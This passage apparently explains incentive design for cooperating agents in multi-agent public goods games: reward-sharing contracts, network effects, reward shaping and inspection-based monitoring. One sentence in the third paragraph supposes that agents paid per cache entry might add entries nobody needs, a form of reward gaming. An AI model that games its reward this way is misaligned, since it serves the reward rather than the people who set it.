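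At r = 4 in a group of five, agents can keep just under 80% of their rewards, pass on the rest, and still gain by contributing. If a contract to do this takes effect only when all five sign, each has a reason to sign, because it earns 3 per round with the contract and nothing without it. In a single pool of 100 with r = 4.5, agents can keep less than 4.5%. A weight of 0.1 on each other member's rewards in groups of five is also more demanding than it seems, because it corresponds to passing on 29% of one's own rewards. The agents get the same amount back when everyone contributes, but they must trust one another to pass on the rewards.

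The network affects how hard such contracts are to arrange. Willis and colleagues found that the share of their rewards agents must give up depends on the shape of the graph as well as the number of players. With suitable transfers, adding players doesn't always make cooperation harder, but in some games large groups must share almost all their rewards. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends this measure to games played over many steps and gives an example in which agents that keep an intermediate share of their rewards contribute only partially.

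Changing the rewards can also encourage wasteful contributions. A flat bonus can make an agent contribute even when r is below 1, meaning that the group gets back less than the agent puts in. In MAPPO-LCR, this would happen if ζ were above 16. Agents rewarded for each cache entry might also add entries that nobody needs. Weights between 0 and 1 on other agents' payoffs reward actual benefits, so they never make an agent contribute when r is below 1, but the operator must then measure those benefits. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that humans should have a say in which values these institutions embed as long as humans bear the consequences.

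Monitoring costs depend on what the operator has to measure. To use weights on the lattice, the operator needs payoff data from the 12 other players whose income each agent affects, and independent owners may misreport their payoffs. Charging for crowding requires only knowing who is using what. Random inspections can be even cheaper. At r = 4, an agent gains 0.2 by not contributing to one pool of five, so if the operator inspects 5% of contributions, any fine above 4 makes defecting unprofitable. However, the agent must be able to pay the fine, and a falsely accused agent loses more than 20 times what a defector gains from one missed contribution.
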